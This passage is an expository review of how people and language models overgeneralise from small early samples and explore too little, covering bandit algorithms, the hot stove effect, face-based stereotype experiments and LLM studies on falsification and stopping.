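# Overgeneralisation from early small samples in language models and people, and why models explore too little

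## What it means to generalise too soon and explore too little

Overgeneralisation from a small sample means forming a belief about a whole group or option after seeing only a few cases of it. Under-exploration means giving up on that group or option before more cases could correct the belief. Psychologists have studied both in people for decades. More recently, computer scientists have tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the same kinds of task, partly because companies now let them make choices that people used to make.

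A manager's hiring shows how generalising too soon and exploring too little are connected. She hires one person from each of two groups she has never worked with, A and B. The hire from A does well, the hire from B fails, and she never hires from B again. First, she infers something about everyone in B from one person, which is a category-level belief (a belief about a kind rather than about one member of it). Second, she chooses what to observe next by choosing whom to hire. She learns only about the people she hires, so filling a vacancy from A teaches her nothing more about B. Third, she stops gathering evidence about B, possibly without ever deciding to.

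Each step can go wrong on its own. Suppose the manager began with no view of either group and updated by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. She would put A's chance of a good hire at two in three and B's at one in three. That inference is sound and suitably uncertain. But if she then gives every vacancy to whichever group looks better, her estimate of B may never change, however wrong it is. Psychologists call such lasting avoidance after one bad experience the hot stove effect. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a monograph on learning theory, makes the same distinction between passive learning, where the learner is given the data and only has to generalise, and problems where the learner's own decisions determine which outcomes it sees.

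*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to study observation and inference separately. Each of four buttons shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red nine times in ten, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, earning nothing for any press, and then names the button that favours red. A player can lose by pressing the wrong buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from the colours, and the researchers can tell which happened.

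### The bandit task and regret

Most experiments use a task closer to the manager's, called the bandit or multi-armed bandit task, in which every observation is also a payoff. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) trace the name to a gambler at a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", that has several levers with different, unknown payouts.

Aleksandrs Slivkins gives the usual formal statement of the problem in his textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019). There are $K$ options, called arms, and $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the player picks an arm $a_t$ and sees only that arm's reward. Each arm $a$ has a fixed average reward $\mu(a)$, which the player does not know. In the simplest version the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so $\mu(a)$ is the chance of success. For the manager, the arms are the groups and the rounds are her vacancies.

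Exploitation is choosing the arm that looks best so far. Exploration is choosing an arm in order to learn about it, at the risk of a worse result this time. Each round allows only one choice, so the two compete. Researchers score the outcome by regret, the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best arm:

$$R(T) = \mu^{*} T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here $\mu^{*}$ is the average reward of the best arm. If 60% of B's people succeed and only 40% of A's do, a manager who fills 100 vacancies from A has a regret of 100 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 20 good hires.

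Regret does not measure whether beliefs are accurate, which matters a good deal for the study of stereotypes. If A and B are equally good, every choice is a best choice, so regret is zero however lopsided the hiring and however mistaken the manager's opinion of B. Bai et al. (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, studied this situation with four groups, each of which rewards the player nine times in ten. A player who only wants rewards needs to learn just enough to find one good group, and may never discover that the others are equally good.

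### Rules for choosing

A choice rule turns the record so far into the next choice. The plainest is greedy choice, which takes the arm with the highest average reward to date. Writing $\bar\mu_t(a)$ for that average, and "arg max" for the arm that makes a quantity largest:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \, \bar\mu_t(a)$$

The manager who never returns to B is following this rule. After one hire from each group, A's average is 1 and B's is 0. Later failures can lower A's average but never to 0, because the first success stays in the record, so A's average always stays above B's. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) uses the same case to explain why greedy choice fails. If the true success rates are 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A, this unlucky start has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, and the manager then hires only from the worse group. Larger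 first samples reduce this risk only slowly. The paper cites a proof that the same failure can follow any number $n$ of initial trials per arm, with a probability that shrinks no faster than in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Early luck can be as harmful as early failure. Russo and colleagues describe three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a greedy player whose starting estimate for each is 0.5. Two early successes on the 0.7 arm raise its estimate above the others. Further tries bring that estimate towards 0.7, which is correct but still higher than 0.5, so the player never tries the better arms.

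The simplest fix is the epsilon-greedy rule, under which the player makes the greedy choice with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks any arm at random. The player never abandons an arm for good, but the rule allocates trials poorly. In another example from Russo and colleagues, a player has tried arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm 3 five times, with two successes. Arm 2 is almost certainly worse than arm 1, while arm 3 might still prove better, but epsilon-greedy tests arms 2 and 3 equally often.

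Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. In the success-or-failure task the player keeps two counts for each arm $k$. Both start at 1; $\alpha_k$ rises by one with each success and $\beta_k$ with each failure. The counts define a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. In every round the player draws one value at random from each arm's curve and picks the arm with the highest draw:

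$$\hat\theta_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_k, \beta_k), \qquad a_t = \arg\max_k \, \hat\theta_k$$

In the three-arm example, this gives arm 1 a probability of about 0.82, arm 2 almost zero and arm 3 about 0.18. The manager's curves are now Beta(2, 1) for A and Beta(1, 2) for B, so the chance that the next hire comes from B is one in six.

The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, leaves nothing to chance. It adds to each arm's average a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when the player has seldom tried the arm:

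$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left[ \bar\mu_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{C}{n_t(a)}} \, \right]$$

Here $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the player has tried arm $a$, and $C$ sets the size of the bonus. The textbook version uses $C = 2\log T$; Krishnamurthy and colleagues use 1, which tends to work well in practice. With $C = 1$, B's score is 0 + 1 = 1, and it stays there while the manager hires from A. A's score starts at 2. Two failures in a row from A would lower its score to 0.33 + 0.58 = 0.91, below B's, so the next vacancy would go to B. The greedy manager would stay with A, because its average of 0.33 is still above B's 0.

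Over long runs these differences add up. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, UCB keeps regret to the order of $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, close to the best that any rule can guarantee, and Thompson sampling does about as well. Epsilon-greedy's regret is larger, on the order of $T^{2/3}$. Greedy regret can grow in proportion to $T$, since a run stuck on the wrong arm loses the same amount every round.

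The textbook also gives a defensible rule for when to stop exploring, called successive elimination. The player alternates between two arms and drops one only when its average plus the bonus falls below the other's average minus the bonus. With $T = 100$ and the textbook bonus, that takes at least 37 trials of each arm, even if one arm always succeeds and the other always fails. The rule is very cautious, and few managers would wait that long, but one hire from each group is far too few to justify a permanent judgment.

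### Directed and random exploration

Psychologists find two kinds of exploration in people. Directed exploration, which corresponds to UCB, picks options because they are uncertain. Random exploration, which corresponds to Thompson sampling, comes from noise in choice. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, illustrate both with restaurants. A diner who passes over her favourite restaurant to try another because it is new is using directed exploration. Someone who has just moved to a neighbourhood and eats more or less anywhere until she learns which places are good is using random exploration.

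To separate the two in behaviour, Tomov and colleagues had 31 people choose repeatedly between two arms and fitted this formula to their choices:

$$P(\text{choose arm 1}) = \Phi\left( w_1 V + w_2\,\mathrm{RU} + w_3 \frac{V}{\mathrm{TU}} \right)$$

$V$ is the difference in estimated value between the arms, RU the difference in uncertainty, and TU the total uncertainty; $\Phi$ converts the sum into a probability. A positive $w_2$ means that people favour the less certain arm, which is directed exploration. A positive $w_3$ means that their choices become noisier when they know little about either arm, the kind of random exploration that Thompson sampling produces. All three weights were positive, so people seem to use both kinds of exploration at once.

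### How a language model takes part

A language model plays a bandit task through text. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' setup, the prompt (the text the model receives) explains the task, for instance as a choice among five buttons, and lists the choices and rewards so far. The model names a button, then a program draws the reward, adds the result to the history and sends the model the updated prompt for the next round. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they don't change during the game, so the model can learn about the arms only from the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

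UCB keeps exact counts, but a language model playing through text must work them out from a list of past rounds unless the experimenter supplies a summary. Models can also give a malformed answer that matches no arm, as *DORA Explorer* (2026), a paper on improving exploration without further training, points out. A poor result may reflect trouble with arithmetic or format as well as a tendency to explore too little.

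Temperature controls how random a model's output is. The model gives a raw score $z_i$ to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the temperature $\tau$ affects how those scores are converted into probabilities: $p_i \propto \exp(z_i/\tau)$. At temperature 0 the model always produces the top-scoring token. At 1 it samples using the unscaled scores, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. The *DORA Explorer* experiments include settings from 0 to 1.5. Raising the temperature adds little exploration when a model strongly favours one arm. With two arms, a model that gives one of them 99 per cent at temperature 1 will choose the other about once in 100 rounds, and at 1.5 about once in 22. The added randomness also doesn't depend on how often the model has tried each arm.

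Chain-of-thought prompting means telling the model, in the prompt, to write out its working before it names an arm. In extended reasoning, the model works through the problem at length without being asked, because its developers trained it to do so. Users can often adjust the length of this reasoning or switch it off. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, tested extended reasoning by keeping the prompt the same and turning the reasoning on and off. The written working may not show how the model reached its answer, as Guiomar and colleagues caution, so a stated intention to explore is weaker evidence than the choice that follows it.

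### Too little compared with what?

How many trials are enough depends on how many choices remain. A manager with only two vacancies left to fill has much less reason to experiment than one with two hundred. Sticking with one option doesn't necessarily mean exploring too little. In the four-button game, the best way to gather evidence is to keep pressing whichever available button currently seems most likely to be the one that favours red, which would look like greedy choice to an onlooker. Judging whether someone has explored too little therefore requires a standard, and researchers use three: an optimal policy, a good algorithm, and people given the same task.

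An optimal policy is the plan with the best expected result from every possible state of knowledge. Finding it requires averaging over all the futures that might follow each choice. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* describes this computation as surely beyond any brain, but a computer can do it for a small enough game. Guiomar and colleagues calculated that an optimal player of their game names the right button 67.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Their human participants reached about 61 per cent, so a model could match people and still fall short of the optimum.

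For larger problems, the benchmark is instead a good algorithm, usually Thompson sampling or UCB. Krishnamurthy and colleagues measure models against both. These algorithms have proven limits on regret, but the proofs assume that payoffs don't drift. In a four-armed task with drifting payoffs, Zhang and colleagues found that people had lower regret than the standard algorithms did. A good algorithm can also form false beliefs. When Bai et al. ran Thompson sampling on their four equal groups, it settled largely on one group and rated it above the others. So a player can form a false stereotype without under-exploring by this benchmark.

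Comparing a model with people shows how it differs from the person it might replace, which is a more practical question. The two versions of the task need to match closely, but people usually see buttons on a screen and may play for money, while the model reads text. People are also the natural comparison when regret can't be used because all the options are equally good. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models and people a hiring game in which no group was better than another, and compared how unevenly models and people distributed the jobs.

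## Forming a belief about a group from a few cases, then stopping

For the hiring manager, every observation was also a payoff, but people often form beliefs about groups from how a few members behave, with much less at stake. In *Learning Too Much From Too Little*, Bai, Uddenberg and colleagues (2025) studied this in six experiments with 1,565 people. Participants looked at faces, learned how generous each person had been, and judged the generosity of people they had not seen.

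The researchers were testing their proposal that false stereotypes form because people learn quickly but sample too little. On this account, people correctly pick up a pattern in a handful of cases, then stop before seeing enough others to learn that it doesn't hold for the rest of the group.

### The face experiments

The computer-generated faces varied along one dimension, roughly from wide to narrow. Across the whole set, a face's position on this scale was unrelated to how much the person donated, but the researchers chose the first few examples to show a pattern. In the five-example version, participants with a positive start saw five evenly spaced faces, with donations rising from $0 to $100 in steps of $25 as the faces got narrower. A negative start reversed the order of the donations, and a near-zero start mixed the order.

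Participants could then view more faces or stop, and finally they estimated the donations of new people. The slope of those estimates shows what they had learned. It is given in dollars per standard deviation, the unit in which the researchers measured the faces. The five positive examples have a slope of 6.25, but the whole set has a slope of zero. The faces that remain after a positive start therefore have a slightly negative slope, and viewing them should flatten the estimates.

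Only the first two experiments directly tested whether stopping early causes the false belief. They randomly assigned people to either free sampling, in which participants stopped when they liked, or fixed sampling, in which they had to view everything.

In experiment 1, 120 students saw 11 example faces with a positive pattern and could then view 110 more. A warning in bold type told them that decisions based on small samples are not always accurate. Those free to stop viewed less than a fifth of the faces on average, and their final slope was 0.32 steeper than the fixed group's. Experiment 2 gave 320 online workers five examples and up to 20 more. Before they viewed any more, their slopes were 2.20 after a positive start, −1.51 after a negative start and 0.45 after a near-zero start. In the final judgments, slopes were steeper with free sampling than with fixed sampling, by 0.33 after a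 positive start and by 1.01 after a negative one. The paper's text gives the number of extra faces viewed as 11, but its summary table gives five or six. The two would agree if the 11 includes the five starting examples.

Individual results are less dramatic. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Learning too much from too little*, 34 of the 62 free samplers in experiment 1 kept a clear positive slope, but so did 25 of the 58 people who saw every face. In experiment 2, the figures after a positive start were 18 of 55 and 15 of 51. The gap was wide only after a negative start, at 18 of 52 against 7 of 48. Stopping early therefore explains only part of the false belief, because many people kept the early pattern even after seeing all the evidence against it.

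The later experiments used free sampling only. Experiment 3 dropped the early round of estimates, in case making them had committed people to the pattern. Experiment 4 cut the starting examples to three, showed them in random order and paid five cents for each accurate estimate, enough to raise a participant's pay by 150 per cent. Experiment 6 kept those features and also sold hints. The false slopes survived all these changes:

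| Experiment | Starting examples | Further examples viewed | Slope after positive start | Slope after near-zero start | Slope after negative start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 9 of 20 | 1.33 | 0.45 | −0.54 |
| 4 (no mention of face width) | 3 | 10 of 22 | 1.19 | 0.28 | −0.46 |
| 6 | 3 | 11 of 22 | 0.69 | 0.46 | −0.41 |

A slope of 1.33 is a difference of about $21 between the widest and narrowest faces, compared with $100 in the starting examples. The positive slopes are larger than the negative ones, probably because people already tend to think those with narrower faces are more generous. The difference between the two columns is therefore a better measure of the starting examples' effect, and it ranges from 1.10 to 1.87.

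Naming the category can strengthen the effect. In experiment 4, half the participants read a hint that attendees differ in features such as face width. After a negative start, their slope was −1.25, compared with −0.46 for the other participants, although both groups viewed about the same number of faces. The hint did not steepen the slope after a positive start.

### Why people stop

Bai and colleagues found little sign that people stop because a clear pattern has convinced them. In experiments 2 to 4, people viewed about as many faces when their first examples showed almost no pattern as when they showed a perfect one. In experiment 5, each participant's first three examples came at random from the whole set, so some saw a strong pattern and others almost none. The strength of the pattern was almost uncorrelated with how many faces they went on to view (0.04).

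Experiment 5 also limits the conclusions we can draw from the other experiments. A perfect pattern in the first few cases has a lasting influence, but three ordinary cases may have much less. With weaker first examples, people viewed 13 of the 25 faces, and their final judgments no longer followed the first three. Their judgments instead followed the faces they had chosen to view, but only loosely (rank correlation 0.21).

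In experiment 6, participants could pay two cents before each estimate to see the person's previous donation, which predicted the answer exactly. Buying every hint would have raised the expected bonus from 15 cents to 90. About two thirds of participants bought fewer than 10 of the 30 hints, and their slopes still depended heavily on the first three examples. The slopes of those who bought more than 20 did not differ reliably between starts. But participants chose how many hints to buy, so the frequent buyers may have been more careful to begin with.

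An older explanation is that people expect a small sample to look like the population it comes from. Tversky and Kahneman (1971), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, named this expectation ironically after the law of large numbers, which guarantees such a resemblance only for large samples. In one of their problems, a researcher gets a significant result from 20 subjects (z = 2.23) and then tests 10 more. Respondents estimate the probability that the second group will give a significant result by itself on a one-tailed test. If the first study measured the effect exactly, halving the number of subjects lowers the expected z to 1.58, just below the 1.64 needed, so the probability is about 47 per cent. The 84 psychologists who answered questions of this kind, some of whom had written statistics textbooks, put too much confidence in small samples and took little account of sample size.

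Someone who thinks this way has no reason to look further, because the first few cases already seem to represent the group. The psychologists thought this way despite their expertise, and the students stopped looking despite the warning in bold type. But the 1971 evidence is thin by current standards. When Peer Community In, which reviews plans for studies, endorsed a plan to replicate the original, its published recommendation described the original as "shockingly sparse" on method.

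People also took small samples in other experiments that let them choose when to stop. Bai and colleagues summarise a study by Klein and O'Brien in which people expected to view 16 paintings before deciding whether they liked a style, but viewed three. In another, by Prager and colleagues, people sampled seven or eight of 36 possible traits to form an impression of someone.

Ralph Hertwig and other psychologists study free sampling in tasks known as decisions from experience. Participants draw outcomes from two lotteries for as long as they like, at no charge, and then choose one to play for real. There are now many such experiments, and the training data for *Centaur* (2024), a model built to predict human behaviour, include 79 of them, with 3,942 people. Short series of draws tend to miss rare outcomes. If an outcome occurs one time in ten, a person who draws seven times has a 48 per cent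 chance of never seeing it, and may then choose as though it were impossible.

### When a small sample is enough

Small samples are easier to defend when gathering more evidence takes time. Suppose a manager is choosing between two groups, in which 60 and 40 per cent of people do well. She interviews equal numbers from each and picks the group that looks better, tossing a coin if they tie. With five people from each group, she picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. With ten it is 81 per cent, and with twenty about 90. For a single hire, going from five to ten raises the chance of success by (0.814 − 0.733) × 0.2, or 0.016, which hardly justifies ten more interviews. If the choice will decide the next hundred hires, the same ten interviews add an average of 1.6 good hires. Stopping early is therefore hardest to justify when someone will apply the resulting belief to a whole group for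 years.

The face task gave participants little reason to keep learning. Someone who knew that faces don't predict donations could do no better than guess about $50 for everyone. If every kind of face occurs equally often with each donation from $0 to $100, as the design implies, that guess has a typical error (root mean square) of $35.40. A person with a false slope of 1.33 has a typical error of about $36.10, so the stereotype adds only about 70 cents.

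Bai and colleagues compared their participants with a simulated learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. After the positive start in experiment 3, the learner needed all 20 remaining faces to reach a slope of zero, and 15 to get as close to zero as people with a near-zero start did. Participants had viewed nine. When the researchers penalised the learner for each face it viewed, its best stopping point could also fall to nine. They chose the size of the penalty for illustration, so this shows only that some penalty for looking would make the human choice sensible. Under that penalty the learner stopped with a slope of 1.56, a little steeper than the participants' 1.33. On this comparison, people's mistake was viewing too few faces rather than reading too much into the ones they saw.

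People don't always stop too soon, and Bai and colleagues call the evidence on when people take too many or too few samples mixed. Seeing more cases doesn't always help either. In experiment 2, people who started near zero and had to view every face ended with a more negative slope than those who could stop, as if they had begun to find patterns in noise.

### What models infer from a few cases

Early work suggested that language models, like people, have trouble with small samples. *CogBias* (2026) cites two studies from 2023. In one, GPT models predicted that a run of one outcome would reverse (the gambler's fallacy). In the other, models did poorly on questions about sample size.

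Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of group judgments in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave nine models and 100 people 39 statements about the behaviour of animals from two communities. The larger community had 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so the proportion of good acts was the same in both. Each participant then picked a teammate from one community. People chose the smaller community 46 per cent of the time and the models 15 per cent on average. In a similar task about investing in two companies, the corresponding figures were 40 per cent for people and 31 for models.

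Mai and colleagues conclude that the models linked the larger group to good behaviour without support from the evidence. Their controls rule out some other explanations. When both groups had the same number of statements, most choices were close to even. When the numbers were equal but one group had a higher proportion of good acts, the four models tested mostly chose that group, so they could use proportions.

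The result may still reflect a very small difference in belief. A learner who starts with no view and updates by Bayes' rule expects good behaviour from the larger community 67.9 per cent of the time (19/28) and from the smaller one 66.7 per cent (10/15). A player who always acts on that difference will never choose the smaller community. In another control, the larger community had the slightly worse record, 16 good acts to 8 bad, and the models still chose the smaller one only 22 to 35 per cent of the time. Even this preference is defensible for a more sceptical learner, who starts as if it had already seen three good and three bad acts from each group and so rates the two communities almost equal, with the larger just ahead.

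Because Mai and colleagues recorded a choice rather than an estimate for each group, their data cannot distinguish a strong false belief from a weak one applied consistently. Unlike people, the models avoided the group they knew less about. This is the opposite of directed exploration, although the task had no later choices that exploring could have improved.

In a different experiment, a model generalised too little from a single example. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used the number game, in which a player sees a few numbers and judges which others belong to the same concept. Shown only the number 15, people extended the concept to nearby numbers and to multiples of five, while OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, mostly accepted only 15. With four examples, the model's answers matched a Bayesian benchmark about as well as people's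 did.

The researchers attribute this to how the model seems to weigh hypotheses. A narrow concept makes an example that fits it more likely. If the concept is "15 alone", the chance of seeing 15 is 1, while for multiples of five up to 100 it is 1 in 20. A model that picks the concept with the highest likelihood will therefore not generalise beyond 15. People also consider how plausible each concept was before seeing the example, and average over several concepts. Bazigaran and Sohn found even weaker generalisation in GPT-4o and two other models. The finding is evidence against the claim that language models simply jump to conclusions, although it concerns numbers, which are very different from social groups.

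### How models gather evidence

A model can draw a fair conclusion from its first examples and then seek only further examples that cannot prove it wrong. The standard test is Peter Wason's rule-discovery task of 1960. Participants learn that 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule, then propose other triples and hear whether each one fits. The rule is any three increasing numbers, but most people think of something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two. They cannot discover their mistake by proposing triples like 8-10-12, because every triple that fits their idea also fits the real rule. Of Wason's 29 participants, six named the rule correctly on their first attempt and 21 eventually did.

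Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave 11 models a version of the task with many rules. The models stated a guess after the first triple and then alternated tests and guesses for 45 turns. Their success rates ranged from 6 to 73 per cent, and every model proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that contradicted it. Extended reasoning raised success without improving the choice of tests. For instance, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33 to 41 per cent while its ratio of contradicting to confirming tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so it apparently drew better conclusions from less informative evidence.

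*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) asked models to identify a hidden category and let them decide when to guess. A model might see three vertebrates when the category was "animal". It then had up to 20 turns to test other sets of three or name the category, and a wrong guess did not end the game. Among 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat had the highest success rate, at 75 per cent, while the best model without extended reasoning reached 41 per cent. Models that mostly tested examples that fit their current hypothesis succeeded less often (a rank correlation of −0.78). The first beliefs here were too narrow and the face stereotypes were too broad, but both survived because the player did not gather the evidence that would have corrected them.

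### When models stop looking

*CaRT* (2025), a paper on training models to know when they have enough information, reports that standard language models typically answer a user without asking for more. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes a related problem in agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by using tools. Agents sometimes settle on one interpretation early and keep to it for the rest of the run.

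Models also vary a good deal in how readily they commit. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, had 12 models infer a secret rule in a card game, deciding each turn whether to commit to a guess. Some were overcautious and others reckless, and this affected their scores almost as much as their ability to find the rule did. All were overconfident.

The most detailed study of stopping found that models tended to stop too late rather than too early. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents questions to answer with a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. On a separate copy of the conversation, the researchers asked the model whether the latest result was useful. When the tool had failed, the models whose judgments they recorded said "useless" 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but most kept searching. After five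 useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Changing the instructions changed when the agents stopped, but seldom made them stop because of the evidence. Three small models tended to wait until the eighth action to answer when told they had eight, and until the sixteenth when told they had sixteen. When one of them, Qwen3-8B, was told it could answer from memory, it answered before seeing a single real result 55 per cent of the time on questions where the search tool recovered after three failures. Only Claude Sonnet 5 showed some tendency to stop because of the evidence without prompting. The others did so reliably only when the surrounding software forced an answer after five results that the model had judged useless.

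The study shows that the number of observations a model takes can be a poor guide to what it believes. An agent that reads 20 examples may be following a limit in its instructions, and one that reads none may have been allowed to answer without them. The comparison with beliefs about groups is limited, because the study involved a failing search tool, and recognising irrelevant text is easier than noticing that a sample is too small.

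No published study appears to have given a language model the face task, or a text version of it, and let it stop sampling when it chose. In 2025, *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* noted that decisions from experience in general had not been thoroughly investigated in model agents. Running the face task with both free and fixed sampling would show which part of the human pattern models share. If a model kept the early slope only when it could stop, the problem would be in its sampling, but if it kept the slope after reading all 25 cases, the problem would be in its inference and more examples would not fix it.

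The existing results lead to different predictions. Models' habit of answering without asking for more suggests that a model would stop at once and keep the full slope, while the search experiments suggest that it would keep reading to the limit whatever it saw. The number game suggests that it might not extend the pattern to new faces at all. A fair comparison with people would also need to vary the penalty for each look, because looking takes people time and effort, while a model has no obvious reason to stop unless the task gives it one.

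## How early outcomes steer later choices and keep a false belief in place

In the face experiments, looking at one more face carried no risk. Outside the laboratory, finding out about a group often means hiring, trusting or working with one of its members, and people who want good results tend to return to whichever group has treated them well. Their early outcomes then determine what evidence they see next. People can keep a false belief about a group because a bad start drove them away from it, or because a good start with another group left them with no reason to try this one.

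### A bad start leads to avoidance

In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa traces the effect's name to Mark Twain, who observed that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot stove again, or on a cold one. The cat's false belief about cold stoves persists because it avoids them and so never learns that they are safe.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argue that mistaken low opinions persist because people repeat what has worked. People who underrate an option drop it and never learn that they were wrong, while those who overrate it keep choosing it and discover their mistake. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, give the example of a weekly lecture series. Someone whose first talk happens to be dull may never return to a good series, but someone who first hears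 the one good talk in a dull series will go back and be disappointed.

The imbalance can be large. Suppose the manager keeps hiring from a group until its failures outnumber its successes, then drops it for good. If 40 per cent of the group's people do well, she is certain to drop it eventually. If 60 per cent do well, she should keep it, but she will still drop it two times in three, most often after the first hire.

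Denrell and March use this to explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. Risky options produce more bad starts, and new ones may look worse at first than they are, so a learner who repeats only what has succeeded ends up avoiding both. In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005), Denrell applied the idea to impressions of other people. Bad first impressions last longer than good ones because people see less of those they dislike. Bad impressions are more likely to fade between people who keep meeting anyway. Most people have more contact with those who live nearby or resemble them, so they tend to hold harsher views of outsiders, even if they started with no hostility.

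Researchers disagree about how easy the effect is to observe. Denrell writes that it has good experimental support, and he also cites field studies of executives' financial decisions. But Rich and Gureckis say the simplest version, in which a person faces a single option with variable payoffs, is surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. The arithmetic holds for anyone who avoids an option after a bad result, but it is still uncertain how often one bad result is enough to put people off.

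### When the learner only samples less

Even partial avoidance can bias beliefs. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) describes a firm that prefers graduates of university A but hires a few from university B when too few A graduates accept its offers. The firm keeps learning about B, but its opinion of B still tends to end up too low.

In his worked example, a learner sees two payoffs from an option whose true average is zero. If the two average more than zero, the learner takes ten more, and otherwise only one more. The final estimate is the average of all the payoffs seen. If the first two average +1, the expected final estimate is 2/12, or about 0.17, because the ten new payoffs average zero in expectation. If the first two average −1, the learner sees only one more payoff, and the expected final estimate is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but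 the additional payoffs are expected to bring the estimate much closer to zero after a good start.

For normally distributed payoffs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a learner who takes $k$ payoffs first and then $h$ more after a good start or $l$ more after a bad one, the expected final estimate is:

$$E[\bar{x}] = -\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the learner in the example has an expected estimate of −0.14, and about 59 per cent of such learners finish below zero. The bias grows with $\sigma$, so learners underestimate an option more when its payoffs vary more. The bias vanishes when $h = l$, because the learner then samples the same number of payoffs after a good start as after a bad one. A learner who sampled more after a bad start would overestimate the option on average.

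Better inference only partly solves the problem. Bayesian learners allow for the size of their samples, and Denrell proves that their beliefs are correct on average across many learners and options. But if they sample more after good results, and payoffs and starting beliefs are both normally distributed, most of them still end up with estimates below the average for all options. Their beliefs can still be correct on average because the pessimists have little evidence and so stay close to that average, while the optimists, who are fewer, have more evidence and end up further above it. Most managers in an industry could therefore underrate university B without any of them having reasoned badly.

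### A good start makes the alternatives seem unnecessary

A group that nearly always does well is much less likely to be dropped because of a bad start. Under the manager's rule of dropping a group once its failures outnumber its successes, a group that succeeds 90% of the time would have only a one-in-nine chance of ever being dropped. False beliefs about such a group can arise more easily from early success with a rival group.

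For example, a player might use Thompson sampling to choose among four groups, each with a 90% chance of success. The player starts with the curve Beta(1, 1) for every group, meaning that all success rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible and the estimate is 0.5. The first choice is arbitrary. If the player chooses group 1 and it succeeds, its curve becomes Beta(2, 1) and its estimate rises to 0.67, while the estimates for the other groups stay at 0.5.

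The next choice goes to the group with the highest draw. If group 1's draw is $x$, each untried group has a probability $x$ of drawing less, so group 1 beats all three with probability $x^3$. After $n$ straight successes, the density of $x$ is $(n+1)x^n$. The chance that the player picks group 1 again is therefore:

$$\int_0^1 x^3\,(n+1)\,x^n\,dx = \frac{n+1}{n+4}$$

| Straight successes with group 1 | Estimate for group 1 | Estimate for each untried group | Chance of choosing group 1 next |
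|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

A greedy player with the same starting estimates would be certain to return to group 1 after one success. The player would leave only after seeing more failures than successes from group 1, which has a 1 in 81 chance of ever happening. Otherwise, the other three estimates would stay at 0.5 for the rest of the game.

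With Thompson sampling, the player is less likely to stay with one group. Even if group 1 never fails, the chance that the player chooses it in all of the first ten rounds is only 1.4 per cent, so the player usually tries at least one other group. But a single failure can then put the player off that group. Suppose group 1 has had nine straight successes when the player first tries group 2 and it fails, as it will one time in ten. The chance that the player picks group 2 falls from 1 in 13 before the failure to 1 in 91 in the next round. Early success with one group thus makes the hot stove effect worse for the others.

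In the simulation of four equal groups described earlier, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) ran 50 simulated players for 40 rounds each. Players who picked groups at random estimated them more accurately than players who used Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling misjudged groups when all of them were good, but when their success rates were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, it found the best group and judged most of them well.

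People also seem to keep an early preference mainly when rewards are frequent. Harris, Fiedler and colleagues (*Biased Preferences Through Exploitation*, 2020) first guided participants through a set of outcomes that made one of two equal options look better, then let them choose freely. Participants kept favouring that option when both options usually led to rewards, but not when both usually failed. When a favourite keeps failing, people try the alternative and can discover that it is no worse.

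### The Toma City experiments

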